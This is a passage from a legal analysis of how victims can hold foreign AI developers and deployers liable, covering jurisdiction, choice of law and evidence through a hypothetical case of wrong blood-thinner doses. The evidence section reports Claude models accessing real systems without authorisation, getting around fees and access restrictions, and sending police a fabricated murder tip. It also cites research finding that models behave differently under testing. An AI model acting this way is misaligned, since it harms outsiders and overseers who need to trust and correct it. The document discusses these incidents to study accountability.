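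Vietnam's AI law applies to foreign organisations "participating in artificial intelligence activities in Viet Nam", which include providing, deploying and using AI systems. Its scope is narrower than that of South Korea's law because it depends on activity in the country rather than effects there. A foreign provider of a high-risk system must have a legal contact point in Vietnam. If the system needs official certification before use, the provider must have a commercial presence or an authorised representative there.

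Under Article 29, a company that breaks the law and causes damage must pay compensation under Vietnam's ordinary civil law. If a high-risk system causes damage even though everyone followed the rules, the deployer must still compensate the victim. It can then ask the provider or developer to reimburse it, subject to any agreement between them. The deployer is exempt from this no-fault liability only if the victim intentionally caused all of the damage, or in cases of force majeure or emergency. An outsider who hacks a system or otherwise unlawfully interferes with it must pay for the damage, and a deployer or provider whose fault allowed the interference is jointly liable.

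Systems already in operation before March 2026 have 18 months to comply if they are used in health care, education or finance, and 12 months otherwise. The law is unclear on whether deployers are exempt from compensation claims during that period.

### Bills in the United States and Brazil

The United States has no federal statute on liability for AI harm. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced a bill to create one, the *AI LEAD Act*, on 29 September 2025. It would let individuals, state attorneys general and the federal Attorney General sue AI companies. According to the National Law Review, developers could be liable for a defective design or a failure to warn, for example, and deployers for misusing a system or modifying it without permission.

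The bill would require foreign developers to designate an agent to receive court papers before making an AI system available in the United States, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary. A developer without an agent could not deploy any AI system in the country, and the Attorney General could ask a court to stop it. A public register would list the agents. The agent would not pay damages, but an injured person would not have to wait for a director to visit, as Singapore's officials did.

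The bill would also make the deployer liable if the developer is insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction, according to the bill tracker LegisTrack. An American harmed by a foreign model inside an American app could then claim compensation from the company that runs the app.

Congress seems unlikely to pass the bill soon. Two more senators became cosponsors in March 2026, but PolicyRisk, another tracker, listed no recorded vote as of August. The bill will lapse if it has not passed by 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends. Durbin is also retiring from the Senate.

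Brazil's Senate passed a broad AI bill in December 2024, but the Chamber of Deputies was still examining it a year later. The Senate's version left consumers' claims to the Consumer Defence Code of 1990, which already makes manufacturers liable without fault and expressly includes foreign ones. That code may therefore help Brazilian consumers more than South Korea's new AI act helps South Koreans.

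### More regulators than claimants

| Law | Status in early December 2026 | What brings in a foreign company | Compensation claim for victims | Who answers locally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Applies in stages until August 2028 | Placing a system or model on the EU market, or output used there | None | Representative, to officials |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Covers products marketed after 8 December 2026 | A product or component on the EU market | Yes, without proof of fault | Importer, representative or fulfilment provider, to victims |
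| South Korea's AI act | In force | An effect on the market or users | None | Representative of larger companies, to the ministry |
| Vietnam's AI law | In force, with time for older systems to comply | AI activities in Vietnam | Yes, mainly against the deployer | Contact point or representative for high-risk systems |
| AI LEAD Act (United States) | Bill | Making a system available in the country | Yes | Agent who receives court papers |

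All four enacted laws cover foreign companies, but only two give an injured person a claim, and one of those is a general law on products. Governments may have assumed that ordinary negligence law would handle compensation, and it often can. A patient in South Korea may still sue under the country's civil law and could cite a breach of the AI act as evidence of carelessness. But Article 4 extends only the AI act's own duties to companies abroad, and negligence law has separate rules for foreign cases. C's statute therefore needs an article on compensation, and its clause on foreign conduct has to cover that article too.

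### The blood-thinner case under EU and Vietnamese law

Suppose first that C is an EU member state and the deployer launches its service there in January 2027. Under the directive, the service is a product because it is software, and the deployer is its manufacturer. The deployer might argue that the patients are really complaining about information, which the directive's preamble excludes from the definition of a product. The EU's Court of Justice took a similar view in 2021. An Austrian newspaper had mistakenly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a toxic skin reaction, but the Court held that the newspaper was not a defective product.

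The patients have a good argument that any wrong dose is a fault in how the software works, because the service worked out each dose in response to a patient's question, whereas the newspaper printed one person's mistake. No court has yet decided the point under the new directive.

The deployer built the developer's model into its service, so the developer is the manufacturer of a component. It could therefore be liable even though it never dealt with anyone in C. A law based only on targeting would not reach it. The developer could argue that the wrong dose resulted from the deployer's design or instructions. It could also argue that it never placed the model on the EU market, because it licensed the model from A to a company in B. The patients would reply that the model reached the market inside the service. The directive does not clearly settle which side is right.

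The blood-thinner patients may have no operator inside the EU to claim from, although EUbusiness describes the new rules as ensuring that victims always will. The deployer sells directly over the internet, so there may be no importer, and nobody packs or dispatches a subscription. The patients' best hope of a local defendant is the representative that the AI Act requires the developer to appoint. If the developer has ignored that duty or excluded the EU market in its licence, the patients may have good claims against both foreign companies but no defendant in the EU.

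If C is Vietnam, a service that recommends doses of blood thinners should count as high-risk because it can seriously harm its users, although the prime minister decides the official list. The company in B uses the model to provide a commercial service to people in Vietnam, so it is probably also the deployer under Vietnamese law. It would then owe the patients compensation even if it followed every rule.

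The patients have a much weaker case against the developer. The no-fault rule gives them no direct claim against it, and licensing a model to a company in B may not count as an AI activity in Vietnam. The deployer can ask the developer for reimbursement, but the developer probably wrote the licence and may have ruled this out. The deployer could then owe compensation it cannot afford.

Patients are in a better position if they got the advice from a clinic in Vietnam that used the foreign service. The clinic is then the deployer and must pay them, and it has premises and a bank account in the country. It would also have to seek reimbursement from the foreign companies. A small clinic might not survive several dozen such claims without insurance, which the law encourages but does not require. C could combine the two models by making local clinics pay first and also giving patients a direct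 claim against the foreign developer. For patients who subscribed on their own, both possible defendants would still be abroad.

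## Which court hears the case and whose law it applies

Whatever duties C's statute imposes, the patients must persuade a judge in C that the court has jurisdiction to adjudicate over each company, and perhaps that no court in A or B would be more suitable. The judge must also decide separately which country's law governs the claim, because courts with jurisdiction over a defendant often apply another country's law.

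### Delivering the claim

A lawsuit generally begins when the claimant serves (formally delivers) the papers to the defendant. As with Singapore's haze notices, delivery abroad may need the other state's consent. The Hague Service Convention of 1965, which has more than 80 parties, including the United States and China, provides for that consent. Under it, C sends the papers to a central authority in B, which delivers them and returns a certificate. B may refuse only if it thinks delivery would infringe its sovereignty or security. It can't refuse merely because it believes its own courts should hear the case.

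Serving the papers this way often takes months, and longer if they need translating. But if no certificate of service has arrived after at least six months, despite every reasonable effort to get one, the Convention lets a judge give judgment without it, provided the judge's country has made a declaration allowing this.

A local representative makes all of this unnecessary. The U.S. Supreme Court held in 1988 that the Convention does not apply if the claimant can validly serve a foreign company's agent within the country, and the AI LEAD Act would provide for such an agent. C could also allow service by email on companies that fail to appoint anyone, but a court in A that considers email improper may later refuse to help the patients collect.

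### Connecting each company with C

American courts demand the most from a claimant. To sue a company based elsewhere, the claimant must show that the company deliberately formed contacts with the place where the court sits, and that the claim arises from or relates to those contacts. In 2011, the U.S. Supreme Court held that New Jersey could not hear a claim against an English manufacturer whose metal-cutting machine had severed four of a worker's fingers there. The manufacturer sold through an American distributor and had not specifically sought customers in New Jersey.

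An earlier case, *Asahi* (1987), is closer to the developer's position. After a motorcycle crash in California, the Taiwanese maker of the tyre's inner tube wanted the Japanese maker of its valve to share the cost. The justices agreed that California should not decide a dispute between two Asian companies once the injured rider had settled, but they could not agree on whether the valve maker's knowledge that its parts reached California was enough to give the state's courts jurisdiction. The patients in C have a better case than the tube maker did because they live in C and have not settled, but they would still face the unresolved question of whether such knowledge is enough.

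English courts give more weight to the injury. To sue a foreign company there, a claimant usually needs the court's permission and must show that there is a serious issue to try, that the claim fits a listed "gateway", and that England is the proper place for the case. One gateway covers wrongs that cause damage in England. The UK Supreme Court interpreted it broadly in *Brownlie* (2021), which arose from a car crash in Egypt. The injured widow could sue the Egyptian hotel company in England because she continued to suffer there, although Egyptian law governed her claim.

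Canada's Supreme Court, by contrast, has refused to treat damage in a province as enough by itself to give its courts jurisdiction. According to Sookman (2025), a Canadian technology lawyer, jurisdiction is presumed if the defendant lives in the province, does business there, committed the wrong there or made a contract there that is connected with the dispute. But a manufacturer can commit a wrong in a province from outside it. In 1973, the same court let a Saskatchewan family sue over an electrician's death from a light bulb made in Ontario, because the manufacturer could have foreseen that someone would use the bulb in Saskatchewan.

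In the EU, a claimant can sue where the harmful event occurred. The Court of Justice ruled in 1976 that this means either the place of the damage or the place of the act that caused it. In that case, a French mine had discharged salt into the Rhine and damaged a Dutch plant nursery, and the nursery could choose between Dutch and French courts. The rule applies only to defendants based in the EU. For other defendants, each member state uses its own rules, except that consumers can sue at home over a contract with any company that directed its business at their country.

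The two companies would fare differently if C's courts adopted these approaches:

| Approach | Deployer | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Within the court's power, because it sold subscriptions to residents | Doubtful, unless it sought business in C |
| England | Within it, because the patients were injured in C | Probably within it, if the patients have a serious case that the developer was to blame |
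| Canada | Within it, because it does business in C | Within it if the developer could foresee the model's use in C |
| EU | Within it | Within it if the developer is based in the EU; otherwise national rules decide |

### OpenAI in Ontario and Delhi

Courts have begun to apply such tests to AI companies, mostly in copyright cases. The Toronto Star and other Canadian news publishers sued OpenAI in Ontario for using their articles to train its models. OpenAI replied that it was not located in Ontario, did no business there, and had crawled the web and trained its models elsewhere, according to Castanet's *News publishers’ copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead in Ontario*.

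Justice Kimmel disagreed in November 2025. As Sookman explains, she found that OpenAI did business in Ontario through entirely virtual activities, such as collecting data from Canadian websites, advertising, and selling services to users there. She also found a good arguable case that OpenAI had infringed copyright in Ontario, and that the publishers' website terms had created contracts there. She considered each of the ten OpenAI companies separately, kept six in the case and dismissed the claims against the other four. The patients would likewise need to work out which company in a corporate group had done what.

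Sookman criticises the ruling for overlooking later decisions of Canada's Supreme Court, which he reads as requiring a company to have a physical presence in a province before it counts as doing business there. The Ontario Court of Appeal nevertheless dismissed OpenAI's appeal on 13 November 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Court allows news publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead* (2026).

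The Delhi High Court reached a similar result in July 2026 in a suit by the Indian news agency ANI. AZB & Partners' *Copyright Puts AI on Trial* (2026) gives the court's two grounds: India's Copyright Act lets a copyright owner sue where it has its own place of business, which for ANI is Delhi, and OpenAI marketed ChatGPT in India and generated the disputed answers for users there. Conventus Law adds that the court relied on the subscription fees OpenAI collects from Indians. These findings are provisional because the court was deciding only whether to grant an injunction before trial. It refused one, mainly because it thought the training was probably fair dealing, a defence under the Act.

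These rulings would help the patients against the deployer, which also sells subscriptions online, but would help them less against the developer. The developer's crawler has probably visited websites in C, but those visits have nothing to do with a wrong dose. In Canada, a company can rebut the presumption by showing that its local business is unrelated to the claim.

### Whether another court would be more suitable

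Under the doctrine of *forum non conveniens*, a common-law court that has jurisdiction can still stay or dismiss a case if a court elsewhere is clearly better placed to decide it. Justice Kimmel refused to do either in the publishers' case. In the blood-thinner case, the patients, their doctors and their medical records are all in C. The logs and test records are in B and A, but the companies could send these electronic records to C fairly easily, so C's court should probably keep the case.

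OpenAI has made the argument that C's judges would need. In February 2026, a shooter killed eight people in and around Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Victims and families sued OpenAI in California for negligence because it had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account but not told the police. Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* that the company replied that "British Columbia courts and jurors are best suited" to the case. OpenAI pointed out that the witnesses and records were in the province, although in the publishers' case it had argued that Canadians should sue in the United States.

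The two positions are not strictly inconsistent, because the publishers complain about training and the families about something that happened in a Canadian town. But the blood-thinner case is much more like the families' case. If the patients sued in A first and the developer persuaded A's court that C was the better place, the patients could hold the developer to that position. American judges often dismiss such cases only if the defendant accepts the foreign court's jurisdiction. Union Carbide had to do so when American courts sent the claims over the 1984 Bhopal gas disaster back to India.

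British Columbia's government also sued OpenAI in California, though it has its own courts, according to Jamaica Observer's *British Columbia sues OpenAI in US court over Canada school shooting* (2026). It presumably expects a Californian judgment to be easier to collect. C might therefore want to help its residents sue in A as well as at home. C's own statute would matter most when A's courts refuse to hear their cases.

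### Whose law governs the claim

Without a special statute, C's judges would use C's ordinary rules to choose the governing law. The EU's rules for claims outside contract are in a 2007 regulation known as Rome II, and courts must apply the law it selects even if that is the law of a country outside the Union.

Its general rule applies the law of the country where the damage occurs, regardless of where the defendant acted or where indirect consequences follow. The patients bled in C, so C's law would apply. If both sides live in the same country, that country's law applies instead. A judge can also choose the law of a country with a manifestly closer connection to the case.

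Product liability has its own rule, which asks where the company's product was on sale. The judge works through three countries in order and stops at the first in which the product was marketed:

1. the country where the injured person habitually lives
2. the country where that person acquired the product
3. the country where the damage occurred.

All three are C for a patient who subscribed and fell ill at home, and the deployer marketed its service there. But the law of the developer's own country applies if the developer could not reasonably have foreseen that anyone would market its product, "or a product of the same type", in C. That wording favours the patients, since a developer could hardly fail to foresee chatbots being sold almost anywhere. It is less clear that selling a service built on a model counts as marketing the model itself. Rome II does not define "product", but judges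 will probably include software now that the revised Product Liability Directive does.

For environmental damage, the victim can choose between the law of the place of damage and the law of the place where the polluter acted. This rule would apply if an AI system mismanaged a chemical plant in B and poisoned a river flowing into C, but not if it gave bad medical advice. C could offer the same choice to everyone injured by AI. The choice would help victims if A's law were more generous than C's, for example on the amount of damages.

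### Where the wrongful act happened

Choosing C's law does not help if that law covers only acts done in C. This has already defeated claims against AI developers. Getty Images, the photo agency, sued Stability AI in England for training an image generator on its pictures. Stability AI is an English company, so nobody doubted the court's power over it. But Getty had to prove that someone copied the pictures in the United Kingdom, and by the trial it accepted there was no evidence of training there, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*. Most of the training reportedly took place on servers in the United States. Shoosmiths' *Getty drops primary copyright claim against stability AI* adds that Getty had no witness who could describe the whole process.

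Getty abandoned the training claim in its closing arguments in June 2025. A later High Court of Justice order, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), dismissed the claim. The judge required the order to state that Getty had abandoned the claim, so that nobody could suggest that a court had ruled on the point. Getty won a narrow trade-mark claim over generated images that carried its watermarks, because people in the UK had received such images. It lost its remaining copyright claim, about the model's distribution in the UK, and has permission to appeal.

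A Canadian court has since applied the same territorial limit. Entangled Text's *Canadian court strikes authors' Meta AI lawsuit* (2026) reports that on 24 November 2026, eleven days after OpenAI lost its appeal in Ontario, the Federal Court struck out a class action by four authors against Meta because the company had copied their books and trained its Llama model in the United States. The two decisions are compatible because Justice Kimmel decided only that her court could hear the publishers' case, and left OpenAI free to argue later that Canadian copyright law does not cover what it did.

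The Delhi High Court was more willing to link AI training abroad to India. It called the storage of ANI's articles on American servers only the "terminal step" in a chain that began with accessing them from India. It reasoned that companies could otherwise evade Indian law by putting their servers abroad. But AZB & Partners note that the court left for trial whether Indian law governs every part of the training.

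The patients should have less trouble with territory than Getty did, because their injuries happened in C, whereas unauthorised copying happens where the copy is made. C's parliament could still accidentally create the same problem if it imposed duties on "developing" an AI system without saying that they cover development abroad.

The history of the Trail smelter offers a way to draft around it. Besides emitting the fumes that led to the arbitration of the 1930s, the smelter dumped slag, a waste containing heavy metals, into the Columbia River for decades, and the current carried it into Washington State. In 2003, the US Environmental Protection Agency ordered the owner, Teck Cominco, to investigate the contamination. The company answered that American law did not apply to what it did in Canada. Joseph Pakootas and Donald Michel, members of the Colville tribes, sued to enforce the order,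 and the tribes and the state joined them.

In *Pakootas v. Teck Cominco* (2006), the Ninth Circuit held that the case did not involve applying American law abroad. The statute made companies liable for the release of hazardous substances from a site, and metals were leaching out of slag on the riverbed in Washington. The trial court later held Teck liable. In 2018, the Ninth Circuit upheld an award of more than $8 million to the tribes for their investigation and legal costs. It also confirmed that the trial court had jurisdiction over Teck, which had known that the river carried its waste across the border.

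C could copy the approach by making the regulated event the supply of dangerous advice to a person in C. That describes what the deployer did, but it fits the developer only if the statute treats a model's answer as partly the developer's own supply. The comparison with Teck is also weaker for the developer, because Teck knew where the river ran, while a developer with hundreds of business customers may not know which of them serve C.

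### What C's statute can and cannot settle

C's parliament can decide which law its own judges apply, so it can require them to use the statute even where the ordinary rules would select another country's law. Singapore did this by letting victims of haze sue regardless of Indonesian law. An EU member state could do much the same, because Rome II lets courts apply their own country's overriding mandatory rules, which are those the country treats as crucial to its public interests. Rome II also requires judges to take account, as far as appropriate, of the safety rules in force where the defendant acted. The developer could therefore point out that it had followed A's rules, though this would not necessarily excuse it.

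Parliament can also widen its courts' jurisdiction, but it cannot make foreign judges accept the result. If the patients have to collect in A, A's courts will decide by their own standards whether C's court had power over the developer. Article 14 of France's Civil Code, a long-standing and extreme example, lets a French claimant sue a foreigner in France even if the dispute has no other link with the country. Foreign courts have often refused to enforce judgments that rest on it alone. A rule that let patients sue the developer in C merely because they live there would risk the same refusal.

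Consent is a much safer basis, because nearly every legal system accepts it. C could make foreign AI companies agree to its courts' jurisdiction as a condition of serving its residents. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld a comparable condition in 2023, letting Pennsylvania treat a railway's registration to do business there as consent to be sued. C's condition, like a compulsory deposit, would probably work on the deployer but not on the developer. To establish jurisdiction over the developer, C would need evidence of a real link, such as a licence that covered C or emails in which the developer and deployer discussed launching there.

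### Terms of service

The patients who subscribed to the service may have given up their right to sue in C. Online terms of service often require users to go to arbitration, where a private decision-maker replaces the judge, or to sue only in the company's home courts. In the ANI case, OpenAI relied on its own terms, which called for arbitration or a lawsuit in California, under Californian law, according to Legacy IAS's *OpenAI questions jurisdiction of Indian courts*.

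Countries differ on whether such clauses bind consumers. American courts usually enforce them. In the EU, a clause agreed before the dispute generally cannot stop a consumer from suing at home. In 2017, Canada's Supreme Court refused to enforce a clause that required a Facebook user to sue in California. In 2020, it also struck down an Uber clause that required a driver to pay about US$14,500 to begin arbitration in the Netherlands.

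C can declare these clauses invalid for personal injuries suffered on its territory. Most countries have joined the 1958 New York Convention, which obliges their courts to respect arbitration agreements. But the convention covers only disputes "capable of settlement by arbitration", and C could exclude consumers' injury claims from that category in its own courts. A court in A or B might still uphold the clause and refuse to enforce a judgment given despite it.

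Suppose one subscriber looked up a dose for her mother, who took it and was hospitalized. The mother never accepted the terms, so they generally do not bind her, and she can sue both companies in C despite the clause. Because she has no contract, she cannot use the EU's special rule for consumers and must rely on the place of her injury instead. If she had died, her family's position would be less certain. American courts disagree on whether a dead user's arbitration agreement binds relatives who sue over the death. Here, however, the user was the daughter, who might be bound in her own claim but not in one she brings on her mother's behalf.

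The developer is not a party to the subscribers' terms either, so it cannot automatically rely on them. But the deployer may have written the terms to protect its suppliers too, and American courts sometimes let an outsider invoke an arbitration clause when the claims against that outsider are closely tied to the contract. C's statute should therefore invalidate the clause for claims against every company in the chain. It need not invalidate an arbitration clause in the licence between the developer and the deployer, which affects only how those two companies split the cost.

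## Proving that a foreign AI system caused the harm

If C's court hears the case, the patients still have to prove it, which is the third premise of the argument for a backstop. They must show which AI system gave the advice, that the advice caused their bleeding, that the system was defective or its maker careless, and which company has to answer for it. The patients hold only a small part of the evidence:

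| What a patient must show | Main evidence | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Which system gave the advice | The saved answer; records of the model version in use | Patient; deployer, or whoever hosts the model |
| The advice caused the bleeding | Medical records, blood tests, pharmacy records | Patient, hospital and pharmacy in C |
| The system was defective or its maker careless | Test results, earlier complaints, internal emails | Developer and deployer |
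| Which company is answerable | Full prompts and logs, fine-tuning records, the licence | Mostly the deployer; the developer for its own training |

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, such as a clinic's own notes.

### Which system gave the advice

A patient who saved an AI system's answer can show that it came from the deployer's service, unless the deployer claims she faked the screenshot. She probably can't tell which model generated it, because a deployer can switch models without telling subscribers.

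The wording of an AI's answer may help identify the model that wrote it. Mingjie Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to tell apart the answers of five well-known chatbots, and it was right about 97% of the time. A court would find this much harder, because the researchers had thousands of answers from each chatbot and knew that each text came from one of the five, whereas a patient may have two sentences that could have come from any of hundreds of models. The method might suggest whom to ask for records, but it would be weak proof on its own.

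Even the deployer may not know exactly which model it was running. *Model Equality Testing* (Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin, 2024) checked 31 commercial offerings of Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave measurably different outputs from the models Meta had published. A hosting company might change a model, for example by compressing it to save money. The deployer's records are much more useful, then, if they identify the host and the exact version.

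An AI agent may leave even less evidence. If one deletes records on a hospital's network in C, the hospital may find only the address of a rented server. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) proposes systems that would link an agent's actions to the person or company behind it. These would help the hospital only if the agent's operator had adopted them.

### How long a victim may have to wait

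Outsiders may have to rely almost entirely on the developer to find out what happened. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models that ran commands on other organisations' servers, got around fees and access restrictions, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. On 18 July 2026, a model trying out tasks on randomly selected web pages used that form to send the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), Anthropic discovered this on 28 September and alerted the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip was sent.

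Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Philadelphia police had a false homicide tip from Anthropic's Claude model in their records, marked as spam, but found it only after Anthropic told them. The model had left the name and contact fields empty, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), so the police had little reason to suspect an AI company.

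Other incidents took longer to come to light. In July, after OpenAI disclosed an incident, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found three in which Claude had broken into real systems, the earliest in April, according to Fortune (2026). The search missed a fourth break-in, from January, which the company found in August. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that it then widened the search, which no victim could have run, to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. SecurityWeek reports that in one of the four cases, 15 outsiders had installed a malicious software package that Claude uploaded.

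Anthropic published these findings and considers the real-world impact of the October cases minimal. It also agreed to give METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, wide access to transcripts and staff, but a claimant in C has no such agreement. The October report leaves the affected organisations unnamed and omits details, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Google's Gemini model guessed its way into three companies' websites during a test in May, and Bot Mutiny reports that Google disclosed nothing until the Wall Street Journal asked.

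The patients in the blood-thinner case at least know which service they used. But each may blame the drug or her doctor, because only the companies can see that dozens of people received the same wrong advice.

### Whether the advice caused the bleeding

Blood thinners cause some bleeding even at the right dose. If the drug is warfarin, a routine test of how slowly the blood clots can show whether a patient had taken too much. The patient also has to show that she was following the AI service's advice and not her doctor's.

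Without such a test, the court may have to rely on statistics. Suppose 500 subscribers took the wrong dose and 40 of them bled, whereas 10 would have bled on the correct dose. The wrong dose caused 30 of the 40 injuries, so the chance that it caused any particular injury is 75%. Many courts require only that a claim be more likely true than not, so all 40 patients would win, including 10 whom the service did not injure. If only 15 had bled, the chance would be 5 in 15, or 33%, and all 15 would lose, including the five whom the service did injure.

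On this reasoning, a patient wins only if the wrong dose more than doubled her risk. Some English and American courts have accepted that test when nobody could prove the cause of an individual injury. Patients would need the deployer's records even to meet this test, because only the deployer knows how many subscribers received the wrong dose.

### Whether the system was defective or its maker careless

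The developer's own test results may be the best evidence. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) uses a question about the right dose of a drug as an example of a harmless request that carries a high risk of harm, and explains that safety evaluations inform Anthropic's decisions about releasing models. If the developer in A ran tests like these, the results may show that it knew about the dosing errors. If it ran none before licensing the model for medical advice, the patients could argue that it was careless.

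Instructions to a model can also be evidence of carelessness. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it had told the model never to log in or make purchases but had not forbidden it to submit forms. A claimant could rely heavily on that omission, but would not have known about it if Anthropic had not disclosed it.

An expert could also put the patient's question to the model again, though the answer may change each time. In 2025, Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent the same prompt 1,000 times to an open model set to always choose the most likely next word, and got 80 different answers. The answers varied because of tiny rounding differences, which depended on how many requests the server was processing together. After he rewrote parts of the software, all 1,000 answers were identical. An expert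 could therefore sometimes reproduce a conversation exactly, but only with the same model, software and settings.

A single failed attempt to reproduce an error proves very little. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs when the UK's AI Security Institute tested it on a hacking exercise. At that rate, one new run would miss the behaviour 79% of the time, and ten runs would all miss it about 10% of the time. If a model gets a dose wrong once in 1,000 answers, an expert needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once. The developer can easily do that many, but the patients may be unable to if it has already withdrawn the version they used.

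Models can also behave differently when someone is testing them. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' behaviour as agents in safety tests and in similar real use, and all six did worse in the tests. A developer could use this to argue that an expert's re-run exaggerates the danger. The argument would be weak in the blood-thinner case, because the study did not cover medical questions and the patients' saved answers come from real use.

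### Which company has to answer for it

The wrong dose could have come from the developer's training, the deployer's instructions or fine-tuning, or an out-of-date drug database. An expert who has the full conversation can try to identify the cause by changing one thing at a time. If the error disappears when the expert removes the deployer's instructions, the deployer is probably responsible. If the unmodified model makes the same mistake, the developer may be responsible.

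Anthropic used a similar method to find out why Claude Mythos 5 had broken into a real company's systems. It edited the transcript to make it clearer that the exercise was not a simulation, and the model still attacked. Anthropic published that transcript so that others could build on the analysis, but the patients would have to get the transcripts in their case from the deployer.

Responsibility can also be shared. In the British test, the institute had deliberately switched on internet access, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. If a deployer ran a model that way and someone was hurt, the deployer and the developer could plausibly blame each other. Under joint liability, the victim could collect the full amount from either company without having to settle that dispute. Tran notes that insurance can similarly pay victims without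 anyone having to determine who in the chain was at fault.

### Getting evidence from abroad

The official way to get logs and test results held abroad is through the Hague Evidence Convention of 1970, which has more than 60 parties. C's judge sends a letter of request to B's central authority, and a court in B obtains the evidence, by compulsion if necessary. If C joined after the original members, the convention applies only between C and the countries that have accepted C's accession.

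Article 23 lets a country refuse requests for pre-trial discovery of documents, the common-law practice in which each side demands the other's files before trial. Many countries have reserved the right to do so, though some of them, including China, still supply documents that the request lists individually. The patients could ask for the deployer's instructions to the model on a particular date, but they could hardly list an internal email they have never seen, even though it might be the best evidence of carelessness.

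In *Aérospatiale* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court held that using the convention was optional. People injured when a French-built light aircraft crashed in Iowa wanted documents from its makers, two companies owned by the French state. The Court held that a judge could order the companies to produce the documents under American procedure, after considering France's interests. C's judges could take the same view, but a developer with no business in C would risk little by ignoring their order.

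If A is the United States, the patients have a better option. Under section 1782 of title 28 of the U.S. Code, a federal court can order a company in its district to produce evidence for use in a foreign court. In *Intel v. AMD* (2004), the Supreme Court held that the foreign case need only be in reasonable contemplation, so the patients could apply while still working out whom to sue. The order is discretionary, however, and the lower court denied AMD's request when the case returned to it. A 2022 ruling held that section 1782 does not cover private commercial arbitration, so a patient bound by an arbitration clause could not use it.

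Some countries restrict what companies can hand over for foreign lawsuits. France's blocking statute makes it a crime to disclose commercial or technical documents for use in foreign proceedings, except through channels such as the Hague convention. French courts have rarely enforced it. In the only known conviction, which France's highest court upheld in 2007, a lawyer was fined €10,000. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law is a more serious obstacle. It prohibits anyone in China from giving data stored there to a foreign court without official approval. Fines start at 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) and can reach 5 million yuan in serious cases. The patients may therefore need the Chinese government's permission to see a Chinese developer's test results.

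A regional agreement could help B considerably. Two EU laws from 2023, listed by European Sources Online, cover production orders for electronic evidence and the representatives who receive them. They let a prosecutor in one member state send an order directly to a service provider in another, but only for criminal proceedings. B and C could agree on a similar arrangement for injury claims.

### Legal substitutes for proof

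Under Article 9 of the European Union's Product Liability Directive, a claimant who presents enough facts to make her claim plausible can have the court order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The defendant may have to compile new documents from its records and present them in an easily understood form, though the court must limit the order to what is necessary and protect trade secrets. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that English and Irish companies have long had such duties, but that many EU countries had very limited disclosure rules.

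The duty applies only to defendants, so if the patients sued the deployer alone, national law would decide whether they could see the developer's test results. National law also governs disclosure before a lawsuit begins. By contrast, according to the law firm Jones Day, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in January 2026 that the separate directive on competition damages permits disclosure to cartel victims before they file a claim. C should also allow disclosure before a claim, since a patient may need the logs to find out whom to sue.

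Article 10 of the Product Liability Directive adds rebuttable presumptions. The court presumes that a product was defective in any of these situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose the evidence it was ordered to disclose.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage. A product without legally required logging falls under this heading.
- An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.

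If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused it. If proof is still excessively difficult after disclosure, the claimant need only show that the defect or the causal link is likely, and does not have to explain how the AI system works.

The preamble's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes. A service that recommends ten times the normal dose of warfarin is arguably comparable, and such a dose would be expected to cause bleeding. A dose 30% too high is less obvious, and patients harmed by it would probably have to rely on the rule on excessive difficulty. The preamble also lets a court treat a product as defective if it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. If judges regard a model version as a series, one patient's successful claim could help all the others.

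Courts can also draw adverse inferences, assuming that evidence a party withholds would have hurt its case. When foreign insurers repeatedly refused to produce documents about their links with Pennsylvania, a U.S. trial judge treated those links as proven, which gave the court jurisdiction. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld that decision in 1982. C's judges could similarly ask the developer for its records of customers serving C and presume a link if it refused.

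A company may reply that its home country forbids disclosure. In 1958, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a judge should not have dismissed a Swiss company's case for failing to produce bank records when Swiss secrecy law prevented it from doing so, but left the judge free to draw inferences against the company at trial. That seems a fair compromise for C, because the company, not the patient, chose where to keep its records.

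None of this works unless the records exist. The EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically and companies to keep those logs for at least six months. Six months is too short, because the Product Liability Directive gives an injured person three years to sue from the time she knows of the damage, the defect and the responsible company. Anthropic's January break-in became known in August, and a company that kept logs for only six months might have deleted the evidence by then. Storing medical conversations for longer has its own risks, so C could instead require services to give users a digitally signed copy of each answer, which would also settle disputes about faked screenshots.

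Incident reports have a different weakness, because companies can report only the incidents they discover. EU medical-device law gives manufacturers 15 days to report a serious incident after they become aware of it. Anthropic would have met that deadline in Philadelphia, as it told the police nine days after discovering the tip, but the tip had gone undiscovered for 72 days. C would need a duty to look for harmful errors as well as a duty to report them, and the reports should go to the people affected as well as to officials.

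### A presumption for dangerous medical advice

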